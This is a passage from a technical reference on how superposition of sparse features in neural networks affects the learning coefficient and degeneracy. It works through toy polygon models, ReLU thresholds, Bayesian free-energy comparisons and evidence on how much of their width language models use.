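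Bushnaq and colleagues derive the same discount by writing w as ε^k. Keeping the weighted error below ε then means keeping the unweighted error below the looser tolerance ε^(1 − 2k). They assume that every constraint would remove the same number of degrees of freedom at full strength, so a connection of strength w removes 1 − 2k times that number. Substituting k = log w / log ε gives the formula above. This formula compares volumes at one tolerance, whereas λ is defined by a slope.

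The discounts add up across connections. At a tolerance of a millionth, a connection of strength 0.01 counts as 1/3 of a constraint, so two such connections constrain the network as much as one of strength 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a rough approximation, because the constraints from different mediating activations are rarely fully independent.

### From weak connections to rare ones

Bushnaq and colleagues consider how strong a connection is, but not how often it matters. Extending their formula to sparse features is this reference's own step. If a change in the mediating activation affects the output only when two features are both active, it adds qw²δ² to the average loss instead of w²δ². A connection of strength w that matters on a share q of inputs therefore constrains the network like a connection of strength √q·w that matters on all of them:

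share kept = 1 − 2·log(√q·w) / log ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and w = 0.1, this gives:

| How often the two features are active | Co-activation probability q | Change in activation within the tolerance | Share of constraint kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on every input | 1 | 0.01 | 2/3 |
| Each on 1% of inputs, always together | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Each on 10% of inputs, independently | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
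| Each on 1% of inputs, independently | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

Two features that are active on every input keep most of the constraint, while independent features each active 1% of the time keep none of it. But sparsity alone isn't enough to remove the constraint. Two features that each fire on only 1% of inputs but always fire together keep as much of it as independent features ten times as common. If the features never fire together, q = 0 and the connection imposes no constraint at any tolerance. The toy model that Chen and colleagues analysed allows an exact test of that case.

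The zero in the last row also depends on the connection being weak. With w = 1, the same two features would keep 1/3 of the constraint. A stricter tolerance also raises the share. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the connection with w = 0.1 keeps 1/4 of the constraint, and the share approaches one as ε goes to zero, which is why the Hessian's rank counts such a connection in full.

Connections that are negligible individually can matter together. For example, 100 connections might each have an effective strength of 0.001, which the formula counts as zero. If all 100 mediating activations change by 1, the loss rises by 0.0001, which is a hundred times the tolerance. Counting each connection separately treats the changes within the tolerance as a cube in 100 dimensions, but they form a ball with the volume of a cube one fifth as wide. By the formula's measure, each connection then contributes about 23% of a constraint.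 A layer with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, so counting them one at a time could badly understate the total number of constraints.

Training may keep most of these pairs from overlapping. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy models often formed small groups at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered with only a few others. If 1,000 features form opposite pairs with each pair in its own dimension, only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs overlap. Features that often fired together also tended to be at right angles, and interference tended to occur between features that never fired together, so large overlaps fell where q was small. However, the right angles can also be constraints. If two perpendicular features fire together, tilting one towards the other raises the loss. The modularity argument leaves out this increase because it holds the connecting parameters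 fixed.

Some evidence suggests that trained language models contain many connections that hardly matter. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a one-layer transformer by calculating its virtual weights, the direct linear effects of tokens and features on each other and on the output. Large virtual weights can join features that never interact on real text. The largest one from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3.

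This supports the premise about weak connections better than the conclusion about free parameters. A virtual weight is a product of several of the model's matrices, so editing the parameters to change one virtual weight generally changes others too. The transformer has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights. The 30% that remain after pruning outnumber the parameters by more than thirty to one, so they could in principle leave no parameter free to vary, even though most virtual weights have little effect.

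### Thresholds leave room to move

The discount assumes that any change in a mediating activation reaches the output, but a ReLU can block small changes. In the toy model, when feature j fires alone at full strength, the readout of feature i before the ReLU is wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the directions of the two features and bᵢ is the bias for feature i. The correct output is zero, which the ReLU gives whenever this sum is zero or less. The parameters can therefore change without affecting this output as long as the sum stays at or below zero, whereas a linear network would have to keep the sum at an exact value.

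Shi and colleagues give an example with three unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and no bias. When one feature is active alone, the readouts of the other two are −½ times its value, and the ReLU sets both to zero. If one direction turns towards a neighbour, the neighbour's readout stays at zero or below until the angle between them falls below 90 degrees. So the direction can turn by up to 30 degrees either way without changing the output on any input with a single active feature.

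A negative bias extends this to directions less than 90 degrees apart. For example, suppose five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, each with squared length 2, and every bias is −1. When one feature fires alone at full strength, its output is 2 − 1 = 1, as it should be. Its neighbour gets 2·cos 72° − 1 = −0.38, which the ReLU sets to 0. One direction can turn towards a neighbour until they are 60 degrees apart without changing the neighbour's output.

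This freedom has a drawback because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a negative bias also shrinks the signals of active features. In this example, a feature at half strength is read as 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 instead of 0.5. A smaller bias would preserve more of the signal but leave less room for the directions to turn. Features that are either on or off can therefore gain more freedom from a threshold than features whose exact strength matters.

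An equation such as w₁ = 0 removes a dimension from the set of allowed parameters, whereas an inequality such as w₁ ≤ 0 removes only part of its volume and so adds nothing to λ. This holds even when the parameters are on the boundary of the allowed set. For example, if two features are exactly 90 degrees apart with no bias and never fire together, tilting them towards each other raises the loss, but tilting them apart does not. Half of the angle's range remains free however small ε becomes, so the effective parameter count for this angle is zero.

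When two features fire together, the threshold no longer hides the effect of turning their directions. In the three-feature example, two features active together at full strength each read ½ instead of 1. Both readouts are above zero, so turning either direction changes the outputs. If the features are independent and each fires 1% of the time, turning one direction by the full 30 degrees raises the behavioural loss by about 0.00008. If the loss may rise by at most a millionth, the direction can turn only about 3 degrees, which is much less freedom than an exact count on single-feature inputs would suggest.

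*Circuits in Superposition 2* uses thresholds to embed many small networks, or circuits, in a larger one. When a circuit is inactive, the inputs to its neurons' ReLUs stay at or below zero despite small errors from the previous layer. A neuron used only by inactive circuits therefore stays off, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect.

In this construction, far fewer neurons are active at once than in GPT-2, where about 20% of the neurons after the attention layers are active. The post suggests that a network could instead get a flat response from active neurons, for instance with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is constant for x below 0 and for x above 1. But the response is flat above 1 only because the two neurons' slopes cancel exactly, and changing the outgoing weight of just one neuron tilts it. A threshold built this way therefore lets the incoming signal vary within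 the flat parts by fixing a relation between other weights.

### Interference from a single active feature

The main objection to this argument is that interference doesn't always require two active features. When only the first feature is active, it can still disturb the readout of the second, which should be zero. Nothing then removes the disturbance unless a threshold does. In that case the relevant share of inputs is p instead of p², and the formula becomes

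share kept = 1 − 2·log(√p·w) / log ε.

With p = 0.01, w = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the effective strength is 0.01 instead of 0.001, and a third of the constraint remains instead of none. The constraint would disappear entirely only if the features fired on 0.01% of inputs, a hundred times less often than in the earlier calculation.

Sparsity makes this difference larger. Two independent features that are each active with probability p = 0.01 are active together on an average of one in every 10,000 inputs, while exactly one of them is active on 198. Interference that occurs when only one feature is active therefore matters far more than interference that needs both.

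The rate is p or p² depending on how the network reads the features. Shi and colleagues explain that with a linear readout, one active feature can cause errors in several inactive ones. Sparsity makes these errors less frequent, but they don't require a second active feature, so p applies. In the toy model with opposite pairs, the ReLU removes all interference from a single active feature, so only co-activation causes errors and p² applies. For features whose directions are less than 90 degrees apart, p² applies only if the bias is negative enough. The case for preservation is therefore strongest where thresholds set inactive features to zero, and much weaker where later layers read the activations linearly.

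A threshold that works in one layer may not be enough in a deep network. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the main source of error in its construction is signal that spills from active circuits into inactive ones and returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. Suppose 10,000 circuits of width 10 share a network of width 10,000, and only one is active. By the post's estimates, that circuit has no error from this source in the first layer, because no other circuit is active. In the second layer, its error is about 0.1, up to a constant factor, even though there is still no co-activation.

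Toy models with a single layer of computation can't show this effect, so they may make p² look more widely applicable than it is. The error also limits how many circuits a network can hold. *Rotations in superposition*, a later test with hand-coded weights, found that the construction worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d their width and D the width of the large network. In the example above, this quantity is 0.01, outside that range. The circuits have more neurons in total than the network only if Td exceeds D, and staying below 0.004 then requires a network more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. The test used networks small enough to run on a laptop, which left little room for superposition.

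A related difficulty is that features in superposition may share weights. In the modularity argument, each module has its own parameters, and the only question is how strongly the modules influence each other. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) notes that each weight in the original toy model mattered for only one circuit, and describes this as very unlikely in real models. It therefore uses a variant trained so that each output is a different weighted sum of the input features, which forces the circuits to share parameters and interfere.

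Two features that share a weight can both constrain it even if they never fire together. In the previous section's example, feature C used up a free direction because its output depended on the sum of two weights that features A and B had left free. If C fires alone on 1% of inputs, changing that sum by δ raises the loss by 0.01δ². The constraint then has an effective strength of 0.1, so 2/3 of it remains at a loss tolerance of one millionth. Making C fire less often with A and B would not change this figure, because the constraint comes from computing C itself.

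## Exact counts in a two-dimensional toy model

The argument from sparsity should be strongest when no two features are ever active together. Chen and colleagues analyse a toy model with this property and derive λ exactly for several of its solutions in superposition. Nobody seems to have published exact values of λ for any other model in superposition.

Their main example has six features and two hidden dimensions, so the model has 18 parameters: 12 weights in W and six biases in b. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen uniformly at random, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each feature is therefore active with probability 1/6, and no two features are ever active together. The loss weights all features equally.

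The solutions are regular polygons. In a k-gon, the directions of k features point to the corners of a regular polygon centred on the origin, and the network doesn't store the other features. The 5⁺-gon has the same pentagon as the 5-gon, but the unstored sixth feature has a positive bias instead of a negative one. Chen and colleagues give these values of λ and the loss:

| Solution | Features stored | λ | Effective parameter count | Loss |
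|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.04819 |

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon raises λ by 1.5. Storing the sixth feature therefore uses up three free directions, even though no two features are ever active together.

### Counting the free directions by hand

Near these three solutions, the loss is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates, so we can check λ by counting the independent parameter directions that change the loss and halving the total. The 6-gon has 18 parameters, and its only free direction is the rotation of all six feature vectors together. The other 17 directions change the loss, so λ = 8.5.

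The 5-gon has the same rotation and three more free directions, which are the bias and the two weights of the unstored feature. That feature's bias is negative, so its output is zero on every input, and small changes to its bor weights don't alter that. Changing the weights could also disturb the outputs of the five stored features when the sixth fires, but those features have biases of −0.282, and the ReLU removes any disturbance smaller than 0.282. With four free directions, 14 parameters are pinned and λ = 7.

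The two spare weights have a limited range. The stored columns of W have length 1.17, so if the sixth bias is −0.282 or lower, the sixth column can be any vector up to a length of about 0.24. An informal guide in the paper's appendix gives a limit of √0.282 = 0.53, which is too large. A column of length 0.5 in the same direction as a stored feature would give that feature a false reading of 0.5 × 1.17 − 0.282 = 0.30. The smaller range doesn't affect λ, which depends only on the loss near the solution.

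The 5⁺-gon stores five features but has as many pinned parameters as the 6-gon. Its sixth bias is exactly 1/12, the average value of the sixth feature (active on 1/6 of inputs, with an average strength of 1/2). The network outputs this constant for the sixth feature whatever the input, which lowers the loss by 1/144, or 0.0069, compared with always outputting zero.

This small gain removes three free directions. The bias has to equal the average, and because it is positive, the ReLU no longer cancels the effect of changes to the two weights. Giving the sixth column a small length u would reduce the error on the sixth feature by about 0.10u², but interference from the other five features would add about 0.19u² to the error in the sixth output. The best length is zero, so both weights are fixed at zero. A higher λ therefore doesn't always mean that a network stores more features.

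A k-gon with negative biases fixes k lengths, k biases and k − 1 angles, since the last angle follows from the others. That makes 3k − 1 fixed parameters, so λ = (3k − 1)/2, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' exact results for k from 5 to 8.

### Interference from a single feature fixes the angles

The previous section showed that a ReLU can leave angles free when it sets the readouts of inactive features to zero, but in these polygons some of those readouts stay above zero. When one feature of the 5-gon fires at full strength, each of its two neighbours gets a readout of 1.17² × cos 72° − 0.282 = 0.14 instead of zero. In the 6-gon, where the columns have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.618, each neighbour gets 0.25.

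A more negative bias would remove this interference, but the 6-gon already outputs zero for any feature with a strength below 0.35, and a more negative bias would raise that threshold. The loss is lowest at a compromise between these two errors, where some interference remains.

Since the neighbours' readouts are above zero, they change whenever an angle changes. Turning one direction of the 6-gon by 10 degrees raises the loss by about 0.008, more than a sixth of the solution's total loss. This is an exact instance of the previous section's objection, with interference at a rate set by p (1/6 here) rather than q. Making the features rarer by adding empty inputs would reduce every curvature in proportion, but would not change λ for either the 5-gon or the 6-gon.

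The result depends on features having graded strengths. Neubauer and Assis reran the model with features that are either on or off, and started half of their runs from a hexagon with columns of length √2 and biases of −1. The readout is then 2 − 1 = 1 for a feature that is on and 2 × ½ − 1 = 0 for its neighbours, so this hexagon has no error when each input has one active feature. With graded strengths, its loss would be 0.083, worse than the 5-gon's, because it would output zero for every feature below half strength.

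Neubauer and Assis don't count the free directions, but we can by lengthening the columns to √3 and lowering the biases to −2. Each active feature still gets a readout of 3 − 2 = 1, while its neighbours get 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. Because the neighbours are below zero by a margin, one column can turn almost 12 degrees towards a neighbour without changing any output. Only the six features' own readouts have to stay fixed, so there are six pinned parameters and λ = 3. A 5-gon of the same kind, with the sixth feature switched off, has five pinned parameters and λ = 2.5.

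Storing the sixth feature uses up one free direction if features are on or off, and three if their strengths vary. Features never co-activate in either case. The difference comes from whether the readouts of inactive features are safely below the threshold or just above it.

### Polygons with more and fewer corners

Chen and colleagues also solve the 7-gon and the 8-gon. Their formulas give these losses for a model with eight features and 24 parameters, if the unstored features have negative biases:

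| Solution | λ | Pinned parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 14 | 0.1349 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 17 | 0.1195 |
| 7-gon | 10 | 20 | 0.1145 |
| 8-gon | 11.5 | 23 | 0.1155 |

Each added corner reduces the loss by less than the one before, and the eighth raises it. The 8-gon has both a higher loss and a higher λ than the 7-gon, so neither favors it. Chen and colleagues found no regular polygon solution of this type for any number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four. Among regular polygons, at least, storing more than about seven features with graded strengths in a plane does not reduce the loss further. This also limits how many free directions superposition can use up.

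The 4-gon is harder to analyse because the loss has no single second derivative there. Its columns have length 1, neighbouring columns are at right angles, and the biases of the stored features are zero, so each neighbour's readout is exactly at the corner of the ReLU. For a model with four features, Chen and colleagues list four possible values of λ, from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. They don't know the value for more features.

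We can still estimate λ from how the low-loss volume shrinks. The four angles between neighbouring directions add up to 360 degrees, so none can widen unless another narrows, and narrowing one below 90 degrees causes interference. This fixes three independent angles, along with four lengths and four biases. The estimate is half the number of fixed parameters, and half of 11 is 5.5, so we choose that value from the list for four features.

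With six features, the two unstored columns are also pinned. Any such column would point within 45 degrees of at least one stored feature, and that feature has no negative bias to offset the interference, so even a short column causes an error. In total, 15 parameters are pinned, and only the rotation and the two unstored biases are free. By this count the 4-gon has λ = 7.5, higher than the 5-gon's 7, although it stores one feature fewer and has a much higher loss of 0.111.

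So storing the fifth feature would give the network one more free direction. It pins that feature's bias, and the feature's two weights stay pinned but move from zero to other values. It also makes the biases of all the stored features negative, which frees the sixth feature's two weights. Because storing a feature affects the parameters of features that the network doesn't store, we can't assume that each stored feature uses up a fixed number of free directions.

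### When a Bayesian learner switches polygons

The free energy formula weighs loss against λ, so it predicts how much data a Bayesian learner needs before it prefers the 6-gon to the 5-gon. The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its λ is higher by 1.5. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, which is a normal distribution that favours small parameters. The 6-gon has longer columns and larger biases, and this adds 2.7535 to its free energy relative to the 5-gon. The two solutions are equally probable when

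0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.7535,

which gives n = 601. Without the constant, the switch would come at about 445 samples.

To test this, Chen and colleagues drew parameter settings from the Bayesian distribution at a range of sample sizes, with ten datasets at each. They sorted the settings by the number of corners in the polygon and the number of positive biases, and checked some of the sorting by eye. Between 600 and 700 samples, the 6-gon replaced the 5-gon as the most common solution. Below about 400 samples the settings were too spread out to sort reliably, and at 4,000 the sampler tended to get stuck near its starting point.

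This agreement is good evidence that λ affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers even with a few hundred samples, though the formula is only guaranteed for very large sample sizes. However, the paper's probability model has a factor of one half in front of the squared error that is missing from the loss used in the formula. Including it would move the predicted switch to about 1,300 samples, so the match holds only if the sampler also left it out.

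The 5⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon, but its pinned parameters make it less probable at small sample sizes. By the same formula, it becomes more probable than the 5-gon only at about 1,600 samples, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both. With 1,000 samples, the 5⁺-gon was the least common of the three.

### What happens during training

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature model by gradient descent on 1,000 inputs, starting close to a 4-gon. The loss often stayed level at the value of one polygon solution, then dropped quickly to the value of another. Each time the loss dropped, their estimate of λ rose. The longest sequence began at a 4-gon with one of its four features switched off, passed through a complete 4-gon and the 5-gon, and ended at the 5⁺-gon. In another 400 runs, which started from samples of the Bayesian distribution at n = 100, lower losses also generally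 came with higher estimates of λ.

If a network's biases are so negative that every output is zero, its loss is 1/3 and all its parameters are free, so λ = 0. Storing features from there removes some of that freedom, and in these runs lower losses came with higher estimates of λ, all the way to the 5⁺-gon. On this evidence, training doesn't preserve free directions when using them up would reduce the loss.

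But not every step in the sequence supports the idea that stored features use up degenerate directions. The last step, from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, raises λ by exactly 1.5 without storing anything new. The evidence for the step from four features to five consists of estimates, which depend on the settings of the sampling method. The estimates for the 5-gon and 6-gon are 7.7 and 9.0, fairly close to the exact values of 7 and 8.5. But the estimate for the 4-gon is 5.3, while counting gives 7.5. If the count is right, the 5-gon is slightly more degenerate than the plain 4-gon, and the apparent rise in λ between them comes from the estimator.

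The training runs also never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has the lower loss and this is the clearest switch in the Bayesian experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that this step may be possible but very improbable in gradient descent. The 5-gon's lower λ can't fully explain why trained networks stay there, since with 1,000 samples the 6-gon already has the higher posterior probability.

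### Denser features and wider models

Neubauer and Assis later varied how often features occur together, using 4,000 training runs with six on-or-off features and two hidden dimensions, at ten levels of sparsity. Every input had at least one active feature, and the sparsity level determined how often others were active too. The hexagon remained the best solution while co-activation was rare. As co-activation became more common, the best solution changed to a pentagon and then to various 4-gons.

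Within each level of sparsity, solutions with a lower loss tended to have a higher estimated λ, as in the original model. This extends the pattern to features that fire together. However, Neubauer and Assis warn that the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings and are comparable only within the same level. Their results therefore can't show whether the same polygon has more free directions when its features are sparser, as the argument from sparsity predicts at a fixed tolerance.

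Experiments on wider models have mostly measured geometry and loss. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, over a wide range of sparsity, and found that the features used nearly all of the available capacity. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally frequent features. Models below a critical width stored only some of the features, though more than they had dimensions, while wider models stored all of them. The critical width grew roughly in proportion to the average number of active features, so sparser features needed fewer dimensions.

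The hand count's treatment of all the parameters of unstored features as free does not carry over to the narrow models. In the plane, those parameters were free for the 5-gon because only one feature was active at a time and the other readouts were far enough below zero. In the main example that Guo and colleagues study, about 50 features are active on a typical input, so some of the stored features will have readouts above zero. Giving an unstored feature a small column would then change those stored features' outputs whenever the unstored feature was active. The extra weights would therefore be constrained, though perhaps only weakly, and such constraints can outweigh the freedom gained by storing fewer features, as they do in the 4-gon.

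All these models only reconstruct their inputs. Hänni and colleagues point out that earlier work on toy models of superposition, including this one, did not cover computation on features already in superposition. In a network that computes, features may also have to share weights.

In the toy model, by contrast, every feature comes with its own two weights and a bias. A model with five features has 15 parameters, 14 of them pinned in the 5-gon, and a model with six features has 18, with 17 pinned in the 6-gon, so each has exactly one free direction. The sixth feature uses up three free directions only if we compare the 6-gon with a network that already had the sixth feature's parameters but left them unused. A layer of a language model doesn't gain parameters when it represents another feature, so it can't keep using three new parameters per feature as these polygons do.

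## Same width or same features: what the comparison holds fixed

Storing the toy model's sixth feature uses up three free directions or none, depending on which smaller network we compare the model with. The choice of comparison also matters for layers in general, because superposition can use up free directions in one comparison and create them in another. Both arguments can therefore be right.

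### Sixty features in a layer of width 100

If a layer of width 100 feeds another layer of width 100 through 10,000 weights, each dimension that the first layer's activations don't use leaves 100 of those weights free, as before. Sixty features at right angles use 60 dimensions, which leaves 40 unused and 4,000 weights free. The same 60 features could share 30 dimensions as opposite pairs, leaving 7,000 weights free. If the first layer represents 300 features that together fill all 100 dimensions, there are no free weights of this kind.

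A layer of width 300 could give each of those 300 features its own dimension. It would need 30,000 weights to feed the same next layer, and none of those weights would be free for this reason either.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Free outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 perpendicular features become 300 overlapping ones | The width | From 4,000 to 0 |
| 60 features move from 60 dimensions into 30 | The width and the features | From 4,000 to 7,000 |
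| 300 features move from a layer of width 300 into one of width 100 | The features and, apart from interference, the function | 0 in both |

In the last row, superposition creates no free directions, but it removes 20,000 weights that may all have been pinned, which could lower λ by as much as 10,000. A lower λ means more free directions within one architecture, because the total number of parameters is fixed, but between architectures λ can fall just because the smaller network has fewer parameters to pin.

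The argument that each added feature uses up free directions keeps the width fixed while adding features, as does the step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. But the count of unused dimensions also applies when the same features move into fewer dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest treating a layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary, as its elementary variables, with fewer components meaning a lower effective parameter count. By this measure, 60 features in 30 dimensions count as only 30 variables, so superposing them creates free directions.

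The argument from sparsity compares a network with one whose features don't interact at all. If there are more features than dimensions, only a wider network can have all the features at right angles. Each feature has 100 outgoing weights of its own in the layer of width 300, but the layer of width 100 has only about 33 weights per feature. The features in the narrower layer therefore can't all keep the freedom they would have separately, however rarely they fire together. Sparsity can only weaken their constraints on the shared weights. The capacity bounds also hold fixed what the network has to compute and vary its size, and they limit how far superposition can shrink it.

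### When packing features together pays

Moving the sixty features into 30 dimensions frees 3,000 weights, but it also causes interference. The free energy formula, n·loss + λ·log n, puts both effects on one scale. If packing raises the loss by ΔL and frees F directions, it lowers λ by F/2, so a Bayesian learner prefers the packed arrangement when

n·ΔL < (F/2)·log n.

For the sixty features, the right-hand side is 1,500·log n, assuming that every weight on a used dimension is pinned both before and after packing. If the next layer's thresholds already left some of those weights free, packing would free fewer than 3,000 weights.

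To estimate ΔL, I assume that the next layer reads each feature through a ReLU, that the loss is the squared error summed over the readouts, and that the strength of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 1. An opposite pair causes an error only when both features are active, and each readout is then off by the strength of the weaker feature. Guo and colleagues' formula for such a pair multiplies the co-activation probability q by the average squared error, which gives an expected loss of q/3. Thirty pairs therefore add 10q to the loss.

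| Each feature is active on | Co-activation probability q | Added loss | Packing is preferred up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.1 | 180,000 samples |
| 1% of inputs | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 26 million samples |
| 0.1% of inputs | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 3.3 billion samples |

The table assumes independent features.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of packing sparse features, because the term 1,500·log n doesn't account for how tightly each weight was constrained. A weight that carries a feature active on 1% of inputs is only loosely constrained, since moving it by δ adds about 0.0033δ² to the loss. Freeing such a weight gains less, and allowing for this lowers the break-even point in the middle row from 26 million samples to about 16 million. The argument from sparsity relies on this same looseness, but here it reduces the benefit of packing.

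The condition also applies to each pair separately. Sharing one dimension instead of using two frees 100 weights, so sharing is favored when n·q/3 is less than 50·log n. This requires q to be below about 0.002 with a million samples, and below about four in a billion with a trillion. With a lot of data, the extra freedom is therefore a weak reason for two features to share a dimension unless they practically never fire together. If they never do, packing them as an opposite pair adds no loss at any n.

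### What a learner does with an empty dimension

Chen and colleagues use the free energy formula to compare regions of a single parameter space. Training also searches a single parameter space, because the engineer has already chosen the width. Training therefore cannot select a wider network that has no superposition, though such a network may be the right standard for someone choosing an architecture.

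At a fixed width, a network that packs its features into fewer dimensions can leave the emptied dimensions unused or store more features in them. Suppose another feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the network ignores it and outputs its average value, the loss is about 0.0033. Storing it in an empty dimension removes this loss but constrains 100 weights. Storing it is worthwhile once 0.0033·n exceeds 50·log n, at about 180,000 samples.

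In this example, filling an empty dimension becomes worthwhile at 180,000 samples, and giving packed features separate dimensions takes about a hundred times as many, 16 million or more. Between those sample sizes, the best arrangement packs the features and also fills the dimensions this empties, if there are enough features to fill them. Packing then leaves no unused dimensions and so no free weights of this kind.

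Placing a new feature opposite one that has a dimension to itself is better still, because it uses no new dimension. Guo and colleagues show that, as in the two-feature model, this always lowers the loss if the features are sparse and independent, so the arrangement without superposition is never optimal. A network can store more features by using more dimensions or by sharing them, and the reduction in loss usually matters more than leaving a few hundred weights free. Adding features at a fixed width is therefore the most relevant comparison for training when features outnumber dimensions.

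### Toy models fill their width

Ivanov and colleagues trained toy models that used nearly all their capacity. Guo and colleagues add that, if the features' directions are approximated as random, storing fewer features than dimensions always gives a higher loss than storing one per dimension.

The wider models are a better test because they had no more features to add. In the main example, models with a width of about 350 or more stored all 10,000 features. Beyond that width, the loss kept falling roughly in inverse proportion to the width because the features spread out and overlapped less, although they could have stayed in 350 dimensions and left the rest empty. In a variant where all the feature vectors had the same length, the average squared overlap reached its theoretical minimum, which requires the vectors to cover every dimension equally.

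This fits the break-even condition. Training used 10,000 fresh inputs at each of 30,000 steps, or 300 million per model. With that much data, even a small reduction in interference outweighs the degeneracy from unused dimensions. But gradient descent might have spread the features out only because this reduced the loss, without any bias toward degeneracy, so these runs don't show that it trades loss against degeneracy as a Bayesian learner would.

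Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied it in toy models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The models stored nearly all the features when weight decay was weak, but only about as many as they had dimensions when it was strong, with little or no superposition. Weight decay therefore affects how many features share a layer, but even the smaller number was about enough to use every dimension.

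Deep classifiers can behave differently, since they may have far fewer classes to separate than dimensions. In deep neural collapse, all inputs of a class end up with the same activations in the later layers, and the averages for different classes are at right angles. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) shows that, in a simplified model of deep networks trained with weight decay, perpendicular averages take up too many dimensions to be optimal. The same bias towards fewer dimensions appeared in its experiments on networks trained end to end. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) proves that, for more general nonlinear networks with small weight decay and under some constraints, the best solutions have low-rank weight matrices.

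Training does favour representing the same features in fewer dimensions here, but the cause is weight decay's penalty on large weights, not a preference for free directions. The training loss includes this penalty, so moving the unused weights away from zero raises that loss. These weights are free only under the behavioural loss, which excludes the penalty.

### Do language models have spare width?

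The evidence from language models depends on which activations researchers measure and how they count dimensions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected ten million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are 4,096 wide. They kept only the strongest directions and measured how much of the model's performance this restored compared with setting the activations to zero. Restoring 99% took these shares of the dimensions:

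| Activations | Share of dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to | 96.9% |
| Outputs of the MLP, the feedforward part of the layer | 95.3% |
| Outputs of the attention part | 39.1% |

Only about 127 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions are spare by this test, even though the test is fairly lenient for the residual stream. Setting the stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed, so 1% of the resulting damage is a larger rise in loss than 1% of the damage from removing one attention output.

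The attention outputs leave about 2,500 dimensions unused, but this doesn't leave the weights that read those dimensions free to vary. The model adds each attention output to the residual stream before any later layer reads it, and other contributions to the stream occupy those dimensions.

Liu and colleagues found signs that language models use their full width at the output too. In four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, they examined the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between the tokens' directions fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. This trend rules out directions confined to a fixed number of dimensions, but directions confined to, say, half the width would also produce it.

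*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found that, outside a small subspace tied directly to the model's predictions, the residual stream had an effective dimensionality of only 33 to 65, even though that part spans thousands of dimensions. Effective dimensionality didn't grow with width. It was 36.0 and 42.5 in two models of width 8,192, and highest in the narrowest models, which had a width of 2,880.

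These scores are participation ratios, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal component. A participation ratio mostly reflects the few strongest directions. If a layer has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1, its participation ratio is 3.9, but all 100 directions are in use, and changing the weights on any of them would change the next layer's inputs. A low participation ratio therefore doesn't mean that most of a layer's outgoing weights are free.

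Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, show how much the choice of dimensionality measure matters. They trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of the hidden layer inside each MLP from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. In the 130-million-parameter model, doubling the hidden width raised the participation ratio by only about 50%, while a measure based on entropy, which gives weak directions more influence, roughly doubled. The extra width thus mostly added directions with little variance. These directions are in use, but whether the weights that read them count as free depends on the loss tolerance, which neither measure accounts for.

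## How much change in loss counts as none, and on which inputs

We have to decide how large a rise in loss counts as a change, whichever networks we compare. This choice can determine the answer for rare features, because their weights affect the average loss only slightly.

### Volume and slope

Suppose a weight matters only when a particular feature is active, on a share p of inputs, and moving the weight by w then adds w² to the loss. The average loss rises by pw². If w can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, any tolerance above p leaves the whole range open. Below p, the weight has to stay within ±√(ε/p), so

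V(ε) = 2√(ε/p) for ε < p.

The slope of log V against log ε is then ½ for any p, so the weight is fully pinned as measured by λ. The remaining volume still depends on p. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻¹², the weight keeps a thousandth of its range, while a weight whose feature is always active keeps a millionth, so the rare feature removes half as much volume on a log scale.

| Tolerance ε | Range left if p = 1 | Range left if p = 10⁻⁶ | Slope if p = 10⁻⁶ | Log volume lost, relative to p = 1 |
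|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | all | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | ½ | 1/4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | ½ | 1/2 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | ½ | 3/4 |

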